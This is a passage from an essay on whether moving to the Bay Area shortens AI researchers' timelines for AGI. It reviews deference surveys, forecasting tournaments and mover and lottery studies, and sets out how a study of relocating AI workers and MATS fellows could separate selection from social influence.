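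A conversation may change someone's forecast through social influence or by exposing a mistake in it. When Cotra moved her 2020 forecast earlier in 2022, one critic was suspicious because the mood among people interested in AI had shifted the same way. The critic suspected that social pressure had made the original date too late, since an earlier one would have seemed unreasonable in 2020. A defender replied that the least accurate input, the speed at which algorithms improve, came from the only study then available, which left Cotra little room to choose a convenient number. The critic pointed out that the 2022 revision also changed several other inputs, any of which could have been different in 2020. Outsiders couldn't agree on how much social influence had affected the forecast, even with a published model and a written explanation of each change. An engineer's memory of what changed her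 mind three years ago would be much harder to interpret.

### Whom people trust

Cotra's forecast affected many other people's timelines. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of those who stated a timeline had worked it out themselves, and that everyone's views might derive from the same ten or so people. Clarke invited readers to fill in a short survey to find out who those people were.

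*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, named the three people they deferred to most on timelines, in order. Respondents could name themselves if they relied on their own assessment of the evidence, or "inside view". The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all prominent writers on AI risk, came next, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone further down the list. Scoring first, second and third choices as three, two and one points changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

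Respondents named more people than there were independent sources. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Some of the people named less often probably deferred to those in the leading clusters, so a respondent who named one of these less popular people might have been relying indirectly on Cotra.

Anyone could respond, so the 91 respondents may not have been typical even of the two websites' users. They ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight they gave each one, and they had to decide how much thought it takes to make a borrowed opinion their own. Clarke suspected that people with independent views had been more eager to take part, because such views are admired. One reader added that even anonymous respondents may not want to admit to themselves that they lack an inside view, and suggested that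 the results showed whom people *claim* to defer to.

One respondent later wrote that they might have answered "inside view" when they really had a mix of confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions absorbed from those around them. They said Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them strongly, though they would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

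The survey is good evidence that people defer to others on timelines, and the number who said they relied on themselves may well be too high. It is much weaker evidence that where people live affects their timelines. Cotra's report is on the internet, so an engineer in Toronto can defer to it as easily as one in Berkeley. Deference would produce a gap between the two cities only if people in Berkeley deferred more, or deferred to people who expect advanced AI sooner. The published summary doesn't compare respondents by where they live.

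### Borrowed reasons

People often don't notice that they are deferring to someone they trust, because that person gives them reasons. In a comment on Clarke's post, a reader called Emrik gave the example of someone who lists technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away. Listeners think they are responding to the reasons, but they may be using them as an excuse to adopt the speaker's opinion.

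A newcomer might hear from her team leader that AGI is four years away because the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling. She raises her probability of AGI within five years from 20% to 50% and remembers the trend as the cause. But she hasn't checked whether the tasks resemble real work, or whether similar trends have lasted in the past. She assumes that her team leader has, so the argument is only as reliable as her judgment of the team leader. If she had read the same argument in an anonymous post, she might have raised her estimate to only 25%. The other 25 points would then come from deference, even though she could explain the trend. She also hears only the reasons that her team leader knows and chooses to mention.

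Hearing the same opinion from several people can mislead her further. If she starts at 20%, or odds of one to four, and doubles those odds for each colleague who expects AGI soon, five colleagues raise them 32-fold to eight to one, or 89%. That would be reasonable if the five had reached their views separately. But if they all got their views from the same podcast, she has heard one opinion five times and should have doubled her odds only once, to one to two, or 33%. She could hear the podcast in Toronto too, but fewer people there would repeat it to her. A place can therefore change someone's timeline without new evidence or pressure from anyone.

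Clarke worried that people become too confident when they count the same view several times, and that groups who talk mostly to one another converge on a date for no good reason. Clarke added that it can be useful for different groups to work from different assumptions about timelines.

These chains of trust can also be long and cross borders, and neither the source nor the listener has to be in California. They can spread correct forecasts too. Another reader, Evan Gaensbauer, who lives outside the Bay Area, recalled hearing in 2018 from more than a dozen people that AI was about to reach some milestone. When Gaensbauer asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. A couple of those people had heard it from others, and the claim led back to Demis Hassabis in London. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning, but the prediction came true about a year later.

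Contact with someone of the opposite opinion can make people less likely to adopt it. Geoffrey Miller, who also commented on Clarke's post, described "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. If a critic they distrust says that current methods can't lead to AGI, they may come to expect it even sooner. A sceptic's talk at a Berkeley conference might therefore strengthen the beliefs it was meant to weaken. A newcomer surrounded by believers might also reject their view because of who they are.

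### Changing one's mind without moving

Many people have revised their expectations of AI without relocating. In the LEAP panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, members forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, and they answered the same question again in April and May 2026. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each member divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for that person.

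The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from the level of electricity to that of agriculture. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" (the level of electricity) as the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" (the level of credit cards) to "technology of the century".

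Few of these people can have moved to San Francisco in those nine months, so the averages rose for some other reason, most likely the progress of AI. The gap between experts and superforecasters also halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, although neither group had moved to live among the other. If the average among similar people who had just moved to the Bay Area had risen by half a level over the same months, about 0.2 of the rise would probably have happened without the move.

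The averages hide a good deal of individual movement. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. Some of this must be noise, since people often give different answers when asked the same difficult question twice. Personal accounts can therefore be misleading. For every 100 people who answered twice, a journalist could have found 15 who had come to expect a much larger impact from AI and could sincerely explain why, and 11 who could do the same for the opposite change. If the 15 had recently moved to Berkeley and nobody had interviewed the 11, the accounts would have looked like strong evidence of local influence.

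The LEAP figures measure AI's expected impact by 2040, not the date of AGI. A member might expect AGI in the same year as before but now think it will matter more, or might expect it earlier but choose the same impact level because both dates fall before 2040. Some members may live in the Bay Area, and others may have changed their forecasts because colleagues or well-known forecasters did. Answering questions about AI every month could also have affected their views. The panel shows that views can change substantially without a move, but it can't rule out that moving would have had an additional effect.

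### Four months of argument

Researchers have run two organised debates about the dangers of AI, and very few people switched sides. If contact with believers easily changed people's minds, the debates should have changed more of them.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which offered prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

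Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They consider this puzzling if people weigh evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about distant events, where being wrong is unlikely to embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk were. Someone whose friends nearly all agree could easily make the same mistake, and Schmidt's remark about "everyone I know" may be an example.

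Neither the superforecasters nor the experts had an obvious reason to defer to the other group's track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's questions after the answers were known and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

For one XPT question, participants forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass as human in a demanding two-hour test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and quickly learn an old Atari game. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38% over the four months. It rose by 35% among the nine AI specialists who answered, but one large revision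 could have that effect in such a small group.

The 30 or so superforecasters are the nearest thing in either study to a group of colleagues. They had good reason to respect one another's judgment, they exchanged arguments for months, and their views moved closer together. This might be partly because they were reading the same news. But if discussion was responsible, it drew people towards what the group already thought, which was that advanced AI was decades away. By the same process, a San Francisco group that began with dates around 2030 would settle near 2030. Members of each group would agree more closely, but the gap between the groups would remain. Whether a newcomer's timeline gets shorter would then depend on which group she joins, and joining a team of sceptics in Berkeley could lengthen it.

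Teams in the tournament also drew on outside opinion. In arguing for earlier dates, they noted that other forecasts had recently moved earlier and that people who spend a long time thinking about timelines tend to have short ones. Some cited Cotra and Karnofsky. Superforecasters and experts working online were therefore using some of the same sources as the forum users in Clarke's survey.

### Eleven against eleven

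The second debate was smaller and more intense. In April and May 2023, researchers brought together 11 people who thought AI was quite likely to cause a catastrophe and 11 who thought it very unlikely. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, discussed it online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

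*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, FRI, 2024) reports how sceptical and worried participants changed their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The small fall wasn't clearly due to persuasion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

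The two sides hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They differed about what would follow, with the worried group expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the sceptics expecting this in 2450. A newcomer could therefore adopt either the Bay Area's fears or its dates for AGI without the other. Evidence that people become more worried after they arrive doesn't show that their timelines become shorter.

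These debates don't show that colleagues have little influence. In the smaller one, the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and most had probably settled their views long before, whereas many newcomers to the Bay Area are young and undecided. The debate also had equal numbers on each side, and participants could end a video call and return to people who agreed with them. A newcomer may be the only doubter in a team of twelve and depend on the other eleven for advice, friendship and perhaps a promotion.

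Daily contact also lasts longer. Someone who talks about AI for an hour each working day will pass the sceptics' 80 hours in about four months and then continue for years. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether people's views would move closer together if they spent more time on the problem and met in person.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found a hint that peers matter more than the small changes suggest. They had asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds about the risk. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their views. Eight weeks of argument from opponents had barely changed participants' minds, but they expected to learn a lot if people they trusted changed theirs. They might follow their peers to fit in, or because they would assume that the peers had seen important new evidence.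 The researchers think the second is more likely, but leave separating the two to future research.

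## Following people before and after they move

To distinguish selection from social influence, a researcher needs forecasts people made before they moved, and forecasts from similar people who did not move. Economists and political scientists have collected such before-and-after records on medical care, voting and trust in strangers.

### How the design works

In 2010 Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, spent $14,423 on the average patient in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients in Miami might be sicker or want more treatment, or their doctors might order more of it. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, estimated how much patients and places each contribute to such gaps by following patients who moved. If doctors and hospitals cause the whole gap, a patient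 who leaves Miami for Minneapolis should soon receive about as much care as other people there, but if patients cause it, her care should stay at the Miami level. Movers' care changed at once by about half the difference between their old and new areas, then changed little. Finkelstein and colleagues attributed 47% of the gap between high-use and low-use areas to patients and the rest to places.

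To study timelines in the same way, a researcher would survey the same AI workers on several dates, some in the Bay Area and some elsewhere, and treat each answer as a sum:

answer = person effect + place effect + date effect + move effect + error

Economists write this as y = α + γ + τ + ρ + ε, with the terms in the same order. The person effect is whatever makes someone give early or late dates wherever she lives, such as temperament, training or a belief she already held. The researcher doesn't have to know what it consists of, only that it stays the same. The place effect is what living somewhere adds to or subtracts from everyone's answer. The date effect covers news that reaches everybody, such as the release of a new model. The move effect depends only on the time before or since the move, and allows for the disruption of moving, whatever the destination.

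If nobody ever moved, each engineer would appear in the data with only one city, and no calculation could separate her person effect from the city's place effect. When she moves, the place effect changes and the person effect doesn't. The researcher can then work out how much of the gap comes from place:

share due to place = (Bay Area place effect − place effect elsewhere) ÷ (Bay Area average − average elsewhere)

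The rest is selection. The design doesn't divide the place effect into social influence and shared environment.

Finkelstein and colleagues interpret the share due to people as how much the gap would shrink if patients were randomly reassigned to areas while hospitals and doctors stayed as they were. It is harder to accept that places would stay the same when studying opinions, because scattering the people in San Francisco who expect advanced AI soon around the world would also weaken their influence on newcomers.

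### Voters who changed state

The most complete model for a study of timelines comes from research on American elections. Cantoni and Pons (2022), in *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?*, used records on about 250 million adults at each of the six general elections from 2008 to 2018. The records came from Catalist, a company that sells political data. Catalist uses the postal service's change-of-address records and compares different states' voter lists to identify people who move. This let Cantoni and Pons follow 14.3 million people who moved to another state exactly once, and another 22 million who moved once between counties in the same state.

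Average turnout in these records ranged from 33.8% in Mississippi to 57.8% in Minnesota. Turnout averaged 7.2 percentage points higher in the higher-turnout half of the states than in the lower half. Cantoni and Pons attributed 2.7 of those points to the states and 4.5 to the voters, so location explained 37% of the gap.

Cantoni and Pons also checked whether movers' turnout was already changing before they moved. If people tended to become more politically active and then move to high-turnout states, their turnout would have started to approach the new state's level before they left. They found no such trend. At the first election after the move, turnout jumped by 40% of the difference between the old state's average and the new one's, and it didn't climb further. Moves to low-turnout states had about the same effect in reverse, as expected if each state raises or lowers turnout by a fixed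 amount. The result may apply less well to people who never move. When the movers were reweighted to match the age, sex and race of people in the states they had left, the share due to place fell to 27%.

Thirty states record voters' party registration, which is closer to a belief than turnout is. Cantoni and Pons describe the share of variation explained by location as only slightly smaller for party affiliation than for turnout, though this depends on the measure. The state figures in the table compare the upper and lower halves of states in the first two rows, and the top and bottom 15 states in the others. The county figures compare counties in the same state.

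| Outcome | Share due to state | Share due to county |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 37% | 6–12% |
| Being registered to vote | 32% | 7–11% |
| Belonging to either major party | 44% | 23–37% |
| Being a registered Democrat | 29% | 20–22% |
| Being a registered Republican | 22% | 17–18% |

Two counties in one state have the same election laws but may have very different residents. County makes little difference to whether people vote, so Cantoni and Pons think the state effect on turnout comes mostly from factors such as close races and the option to register on election day. County matters more for party affiliation, which also changed more gradually than turnout after people moved, especially when both states had the same rules for primary elections. Cantoni and Pons take this as a sign that the people around a voter have more influence on her party than on whether she votes. If colleagues change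 newcomers' AI timelines, that change should also build up over months or years.

In the study's second calculation, giving every state the same kind of voters would remove 64% of the variance in turnout between states, and giving every state the same place effect would remove 42%. These add up to more than 100% because states whose residents are inclined to vote also tend to have conditions that encourage voting, so such shares can't be read as separate parts of a total. The Bay Area may have a similar overlap, with people inclined to expect advanced AI soon living in surroundings that encourage that expectation.

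### Why timelines might differ

The share for AI workers could be larger or smaller than the 37% found for turnout. Young voters adapted far more than old ones, with location explaining 47% of the turnout gap among people under 30 and 17% among people aged 60 or over. If young AI workers are as adaptable, moving to a new city might affect them a good deal.

Hardly anyone chooses a state for its turnout, but an engineer may well choose San Francisco because she expects AGI soon, so selection is stronger among AI workers than among voters. The engineer could also have read the same blogs and used the same public models in Toronto, whereas someone in Mississippi can't vote under Minnesota's election rules.

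Research on other attitudes is mixed on whether moving changes people's views. In *Geographic Divides and Cosmopolitanism*, Maxwell (2020) used the Swiss Household Panel, a long-running survey, to study why city dwellers favour immigration and international ties more than people in the countryside do. He found no evidence that moving to a large city made people more cosmopolitan or that moving to a small town made them less so, and concluded that the divide comes mainly from who lives where. But *Migration and Trust*, which uses the same panel, found that people who moved to a canton with higher or lower trust in strangers adapted to the local level within the first few years. If moving within Switzerland can affect one attitude but not another, finding out whether moving changes people's AI timelines requires data on those timelines.

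### Four dates

Suppose a researcher surveys AI workers who live outside the Bay Area, then surveys them again two years later, after some have moved there. The figures are invented, and each is the average date by which a group's members give AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 2035 | 2030 | 5 years earlier |
| Non-movers | 2040 | 2038 | 2 years earlier |
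| Gap | 5 years | 8 years | 3 years wider |

Someone who saw only the second survey would find an eight-year gap and could attribute all of it to the region. Someone who followed only the movers would conclude that San Francisco had taken five years off their timelines. But the non-movers' dates also became two years earlier, so two of the movers' five years would probably have happened anyway. Of the final eight-year gap, five years existed before anyone moved, and three appeared afterwards. If Bay Area workers as a whole also average 2030, and everyone elsewhere averages 2038, the share due to place is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. (The resemblance to the result for turnout is an accident of the numbers.)

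The calculation is valid only if the movers, had they stayed at home, would have brought their dates forward by the same two years as the non-movers. Economists call this condition parallel trends. If the movers would have brought their dates forward by four years, because they trusted trend lines more and a new model impressed them more, then the place effect is only one year and selection accounts for the other seven.

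### Errors and their direction

Movers' beliefs may already be changing before they leave. Suppose that two years before the first survey in the table, the future movers had expected advanced AI in 2038 and the others in 2041. The gap was then three years, and it grew to five before anyone moved. At that pace it would have reached seven by the final survey even if nobody had moved, so the effect of the place would be one year instead of three. Engineers whose timelines are rapidly getting shorter are likely to apply to OpenAI, so ignoring earlier trends will usually make the place look more influential than it is. Cantoni and Pons found that people who changed county had started to vote more like their new neighbours before they moved, and that people who moved to more Republican states had already become slightly more Republican.

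Several surveys before the move can reveal a gradual change like this, but they may miss a sudden one. If someone changes her mind in March, accepts a job in San Francisco in April and next answers the survey in June, after moving, her change of mind will look like an effect of living there. Cantoni and Pons could not directly test for shocks that coincided with a move. A temporary change causes the opposite error. If people apply for jobs during a burst of enthusiasm that would have faded at home, their last forecast before the move gives an unusually early date for advanced AI, and the fading of that enthusiasm after the move hides some of the region's influence.

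Disappointed movers may also leave. Suppose 80 of 100 movers now expect advanced AI in 2029 and the other 20 expect it in 2034, for an average of 2030. If the 20 go home and the researcher surveys only those who remain, the average will be 2029 and the place effect will appear to be four years rather than three. The effect would appear too small if the people with the shortest timelines left first, as may have happened when many of OpenAI's safety staff resigned in 2024. Researchers can avoid both errors by continuing to survey everyone who moved, including those who leave.

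A model release may coincide with the move. Subtracting the non-movers' change removes the effect of the release only if both groups react equally. Movers who trust trend lines may react more, which would exaggerate the place effect. They may also react less if they, unlike most people who stayed, already expected such a model. One safeguard is to compare early movers with late ones, as *Migration and Trust* does for Swiss migrants. For example, researchers could compare engineers who arrive in 2027 with engineers who won't move until 2029. Both groups eventually choose San Francisco, so they probably react to new models more similarly than movers and lifelong Torontonians do. Any effect of early access to a model may disappear after its release, so the surveys have to continue long enough to check whether it does.

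Asking people already in San Francisco what they used to think is quicker than following them over time, but their memories may be unreliable. Someone who now says 2030 may find it hard to believe that she ever said 2035. Suppose the movers remember their old average as 2032, and the non-movers remember theirs as 2039 instead of 2040. The movers' dates will seem to have come forward by two years and the non-movers' by one, so the place effect will appear to be one year instead of three, and selection will appear to account for seven of the eight years between the groups. People who enjoy telling a conversion story might instead exaggerate how much their views changed. Old emails, blog posts and recorded bets are better evidence than memory, though people who publish forecasts are an unusual group.

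Contact before arrival also makes social influence look smaller. If the movers' average forecast shifts from 2040 to 2035 during a year of reading Berkeley blogs and talking online to researchers there, and the first survey comes after that year, the five-year shift will look like selection. A late first survey increases this error, because someone with a job offer may already have spent weeks talking to her future colleagues.

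### The researchers surveyed twice

Some AI researchers answered the same question about AGI in 2016 and again in 2019. Grace and several co-authors ran the first survey, of researchers who had published at two leading conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up survey sent to all 352 people who had taken part. It used the original wording, which asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Eighty-four people replied, and 49 gave usable answers that could be matched to their earlier ones.

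For these 49, the date for even odds moved from 2062 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues did not find the change statistically significant, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance. New samples of researchers gave 2058 in 2016 and 2060 in 2019, but the 2019 question used a different definition, covering only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The 49 people who answered twice are therefore the cleaner comparison, despite their small number.

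Their answers show why a study of movers needs non-movers. Suppose a group of researchers had moved to San Francisco between the two surveys and said 2062 both times. The move would seem to have had no effect on them, but their second date would be 14 years earlier than expected from the answers of the 49.

People also don't seem to revise all their expectations about AI together. People in the fresh 2019 sample gave earlier dates than those in the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 specific achievements. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level AI hardly changed. Researchers who ask only about AGI could miss a large shift in what people expect from AI in the next few years.

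Zhang and colleagues weren't studying the effect of moving, and at most a handful of the 49 people they followed would have moved to the Bay Area. They recommended following larger samples for longer than three years.

### A study that could work

Recruitment has to start before people decide to move. A researcher could invite people who publish at the main AI conferences, doctoral students in machine learning who are about to finish, and people who sign up for career advice about AI, wherever they live. Applicants to laboratories and fellowships would also be useful, but some of them will have already decided to move.

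If one in twenty participants moves to the Bay Area within two years, a study of 4,000 people will include 200 movers. Suppose individual changes in the probability of AGI within five years have a standard deviation of 25 points. The estimated place effect would have a margin of error of about 4 points if everyone kept answering. If only 14% gave usable answers later, as in the group that Zhang and colleagues contacted again, 28 movers would remain. The margin would then be almost 10 points, and a real effect of 10 points would be barely distinguishable from zero. The study should therefore pay participants and keep each survey to ten minutes. It should also make an extra effort to retain company staff, since people who answered the main 2019 survey were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't answer.

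Each survey should ask for the probability that AGI will exist by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2050, and the form of the question should stay the same because it may affect the answers. In 2019, people who had to name the year in which human-level AI would reach a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than people who had to give its probability by a given year. Zhang and colleagues caution that this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made, but the 2016 survey found the same pattern.

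At the start, the researcher should also ask participants how likely they are to move, how well they think technological trends predict the future, and what they expect from a few technologies other than AI. The researcher can then compare movers with people who stayed but had said they were just as likely to move and had trusted trends as much. Later surveys should record where each person lives and works, how many days a month they spend in the Bay Area, whether they use unreleased models, whether they own shares in an AI company, and whose forecasts they rely on.

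The surveys should take place every three months for at least three years. Most movers would then have answered several times before deciding to move and several times after arriving. If their timelines shorten between the decision and the arrival, the researcher can detect that change and avoid mistaking it for selection or for the effect of living in the Bay Area.

People who leave the Bay Area provide a check, but they should be analyzed separately from people who arrive. Hull (2018), in *Estimating Treatment Effects in Mover Designs*, shows that with two places and two dates, the standard calculation averages four comparisons. It compares both those who arrive and those who leave with the people who stay in each place. Part of that average makes sense only if a place has no lasting effect on people who have left it. This may be roughly true of voter turnout, since a state's election rules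 stop applying to people when they move away. It is much less plausible for AI timelines, because an engineer who returns to Toronto still remembers the arguments she heard. If arriving brings forward the date people expect advanced AI by three years and leaving does nothing, an average of the two will understate the effect of arriving.

People who leave the Bay Area are most informative when researchers compare them with people who stay. If the leavers' timelines grow longer in the months after they go, their belief probably depended on daily contact or on continued access to new models. If their timelines were already growing longer beforehand, doubt may have been why they left. Timelines that stay short are harder to interpret, because San Francisco may have persuaded these people permanently, or they may have held the belief before they moved there.

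Remote staff can help to separate the effect of the city from that of the employer. Suppose people who join the same laboratories but work from home change their forecasts from 2036 to 2032, a shift of four years, compared with two for the non-movers and five for the movers. The employer would then account for two of the three years in the place effect, through online contact with colleagues, access to internal models, and company shares. Living in San Francisco would account for the remaining year. If face-to-face contact matters, staff who visit for one week a month should fall between the remote staff and the movers.

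Remote staff are probably older than movers and more likely to have families, and older people may be slower to change their minds. Employees who transfer from a laboratory's London office to its San Francisco office are a better comparison, because they change cities without changing employers. But they also choose whether to move, and only random assignment would remove that choice.

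## Using lotteries, waiting lists and cutoffs

Suppose 200 engineers want to move to San Francisco for a training programme that has room for 100, and the organisers draw names from a hat. The draw doesn't depend on anything about the applicants, so about half of those who trust trend lines will win, as will about half of those who would soon shorten their timelines wherever they lived. If next year's models would have convinced 60 of the 200 at home, about 30 of them will win places and about 30 will lose. These conversions cancel out when a researcher compares the two groups, so any remaining difference comes from winning, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The movers design has to assume that the two groups have parallel trends, but a fair draw makes this true on average.

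Economists have already used a visa lottery to study beliefs. Pakistan allocates many of its places on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, by lottery. For *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer surveyed 1,600 applicants five to eight months after the January 2006 pilgrimage. Most pilgrims had spent 40 days in Mecca and Medina. The pilgrimage made people 26% more likely to pray regularly in a mosque and 22% more likely to say that people of different religions are equal.

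Some of the changes were larger among people who travelled in small parties and so probably met more strangers. Clingingsmith and colleagues therefore think contact with other pilgrims was the likely cause. They also suspect the effect depends on pilgrims' initial views. Pakistanis came home more favourable to women's education and work, but pilgrims from more liberal countries might become less favourable if everyone moves towards the average view of the people they meet. An engineer who already expects AGI in 2028 could likewise come to expect it later in San Francisco.

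Lotteries can also show how inaccurate other methods are. New Zealand admits a quota of Tongans each year by ballot, and *How important is selection?* compared the incomes of migrants with those of applicants whose names weren't drawn. Most methods that ignored the ballot overstated the income gain from migrating, by 20 to 82%. Comparing changes over time, as the movers design does, was among the more accurate of these methods but still overstated the gain.

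### From an offer to the effect of living there

Some people who win a place will turn it down, and some who lose will move anyway. It is therefore safer to compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who didn't, and then adjust for how many people moved because of the offer. Comparing those who end up in the Bay Area with those who don't would bring selection back, because the losers who most want to move are the most likely to find another way in.

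Suppose that 70% of people with an offer live in the Bay Area a year later, compared with 10% of those without one, and that people with an offer expect AGI 1.2 years earlier on average. The offer changed where 60 people in every 100 live. If it affected nobody else's forecast, those 60 must account for the whole shift:

effect of residence = 1.2 ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 2 years

This calculation uses the offer as an instrument, as Clingingsmith and colleagues did with the visa lottery. The two years are an average for the 60 in 100 people who would live in the Bay Area only if they got an offer. The calculation does not cover the 10 who would have moved anyway, who may be the firmest believers, or the 30 who would have stayed at home either way.

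It also assumes that an offer never keeps away someone who would otherwise have moved, and that an offer changes people's forecasts only by changing where they live. The second assumption is hard to believe for a fellowship that also provides a mentor and a research project.

### Drawing lots among equal candidates

MATS, the AI safety fellowship, is a good candidate for such a study because it already brings groups of newcomers to Berkeley. Most past fellows worked there, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. The summer 2026 programme was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The winter programme runs for 12 weeks from January 19, 2027, in Berkeley and London.

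Applicants for the winter programme wrote short answers and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who got through applied to "streams", which are research groups led by one or more mentors. Applicants for empirical research first had to pass an extra round of tests on coding and research judgment. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, often after interviews, and MATS matched mentors with applicants using both sides' rankings.

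None of this selection is deliberately random. A mentor who expects AGI in 2029 may prefer an applicant whose project makes sense only if AGI is close, so fellows could have shorter timelines than rejected applicants before the programme starts.

MATS could change this without lowering its standards by asking mentors to mark the applicants they would be equally happy to take, then drawing lots among them. If a mentor has one place left and three equal candidates, the researcher compares the winner with the two losers. The mentor has to accept the result, even if a favourite loses. The researcher also has to compare people within the same draw, because someone with a one-in-three chance may differ from someone with a one-in-two chance. MATS sent its winter offers in November, so the draw would have to wait for a later cohort.

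The result would apply to borderline applicants to a safety fellowship. Many of them may already expect advanced AI soon, so time in Berkeley could shorten their timelines less. An engineer who joins OpenAI mainly for the pay might react quite differently.

A programme could also put the equal candidates on a waiting list in random order and go down it as people decline. Offers stop when the last place is filled, so the last person to get an offer always accepts, and the group that got offers contains too many people who were willing to move. Suppose there is one place and half the people on the list would accept it. Half the time the first person accepts, and then everyone who got an offer was willing to move, while the people further down are a mixture. The researcher can avoid this bias by deciding, before any replies arrive, to compare the people who get first-round offers with everyone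 else on the list, regardless of who ends up with the places.

### Just above and just below a line

If the organisers won't draw lots, researchers may be able to use an admission score instead. Suppose a fellowship admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. An applicant with 71 and an applicant with 69 may differ only because one of them guessed a test question correctly. In a method called regression discontinuity, the researcher plots later forecasts against scores and looks for a sudden jump at 70. A gradual slope wouldn't show that the fellowship changed forecasts, since better applicants may have different timelines anyway.

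The cutoff method fails if somebody can adjust scores to move candidates across the cutoff. An assessor who raises a candidate from 69 to 70 because she talks well about AGI reintroduces selection into the comparison. An unusual number of people with exactly 70 would be a warning sign, as would a jump at 70 in forecasts that applicants made before the decision. Even when it works, the method measures the place effect only for people near the cutoff. It also makes little use of data from most applicants, because the data from somebody who scored 95 are of little help in estimating the effect at 70.

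MATS has no single admission score, but each mentor's ranking could serve as a small cutoff between the last person admitted to a stream and the next person on the list. Offers also depend on applicants' preferences, so someone may have missed a place in one stream because she ranked another higher. The researcher would need both the mentors' and the applicants' rankings to find people who had the same preferences but fell on different sides of a cutoff.

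A pass mark in an early test would be easier to use but much weaker, because passing gives an applicant only a chance of a place. If passing raises the chance of living in Berkeley by 15 percentage points, a two-year effect of residence will appear as a difference of only 0.3 years between people who narrowly passed and people who narrowly failed.

### Berkeley or London

None of these comparisons separates the effect of being in Berkeley from the effect of the fellowship. Fellows get a mentor, seminars and a group of peers, all of which could change their timelines in any city. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one respondent called getting to know the field "an osmosis process" and listed seminars, peers, mentors and people at parties. Only some of those would be available outside Berkeley.

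Fellows in London get much the same programme, so comparing them with fellows in Berkeley would remove most of this problem if chance decided who went where, but at present it doesn't. Fellows typically choose London to be near their mentor or because they prefer Britain, and MATS can usually offer a place there to people who can't get an American visa. MATS says roughly half of its fellows are international. Some subjects are also tied to a site. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows in the autumn 2026 stream run by the Alignment Research Center, a small group that does mathematical work on neural networks, worked from its Berkeley offices.

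An earlier cohort shows how unevenly scholars can be sorted between locations. In 2024, 36 scholars continued their research for four months after the main programme. MATS reported that 45% of them worked in London, 11% in Berkeley and 45% remotely. Those who worked remotely mostly cited visas and personal reasons, and some who lived in the United States preferred not to be in Berkeley. If the Berkeley scholars had expected advanced AI soonest, their nationality, research topic or liking for the place could have explained it. Even the remote scholars had already spent weeks among people who work on AI safety during the main programme.

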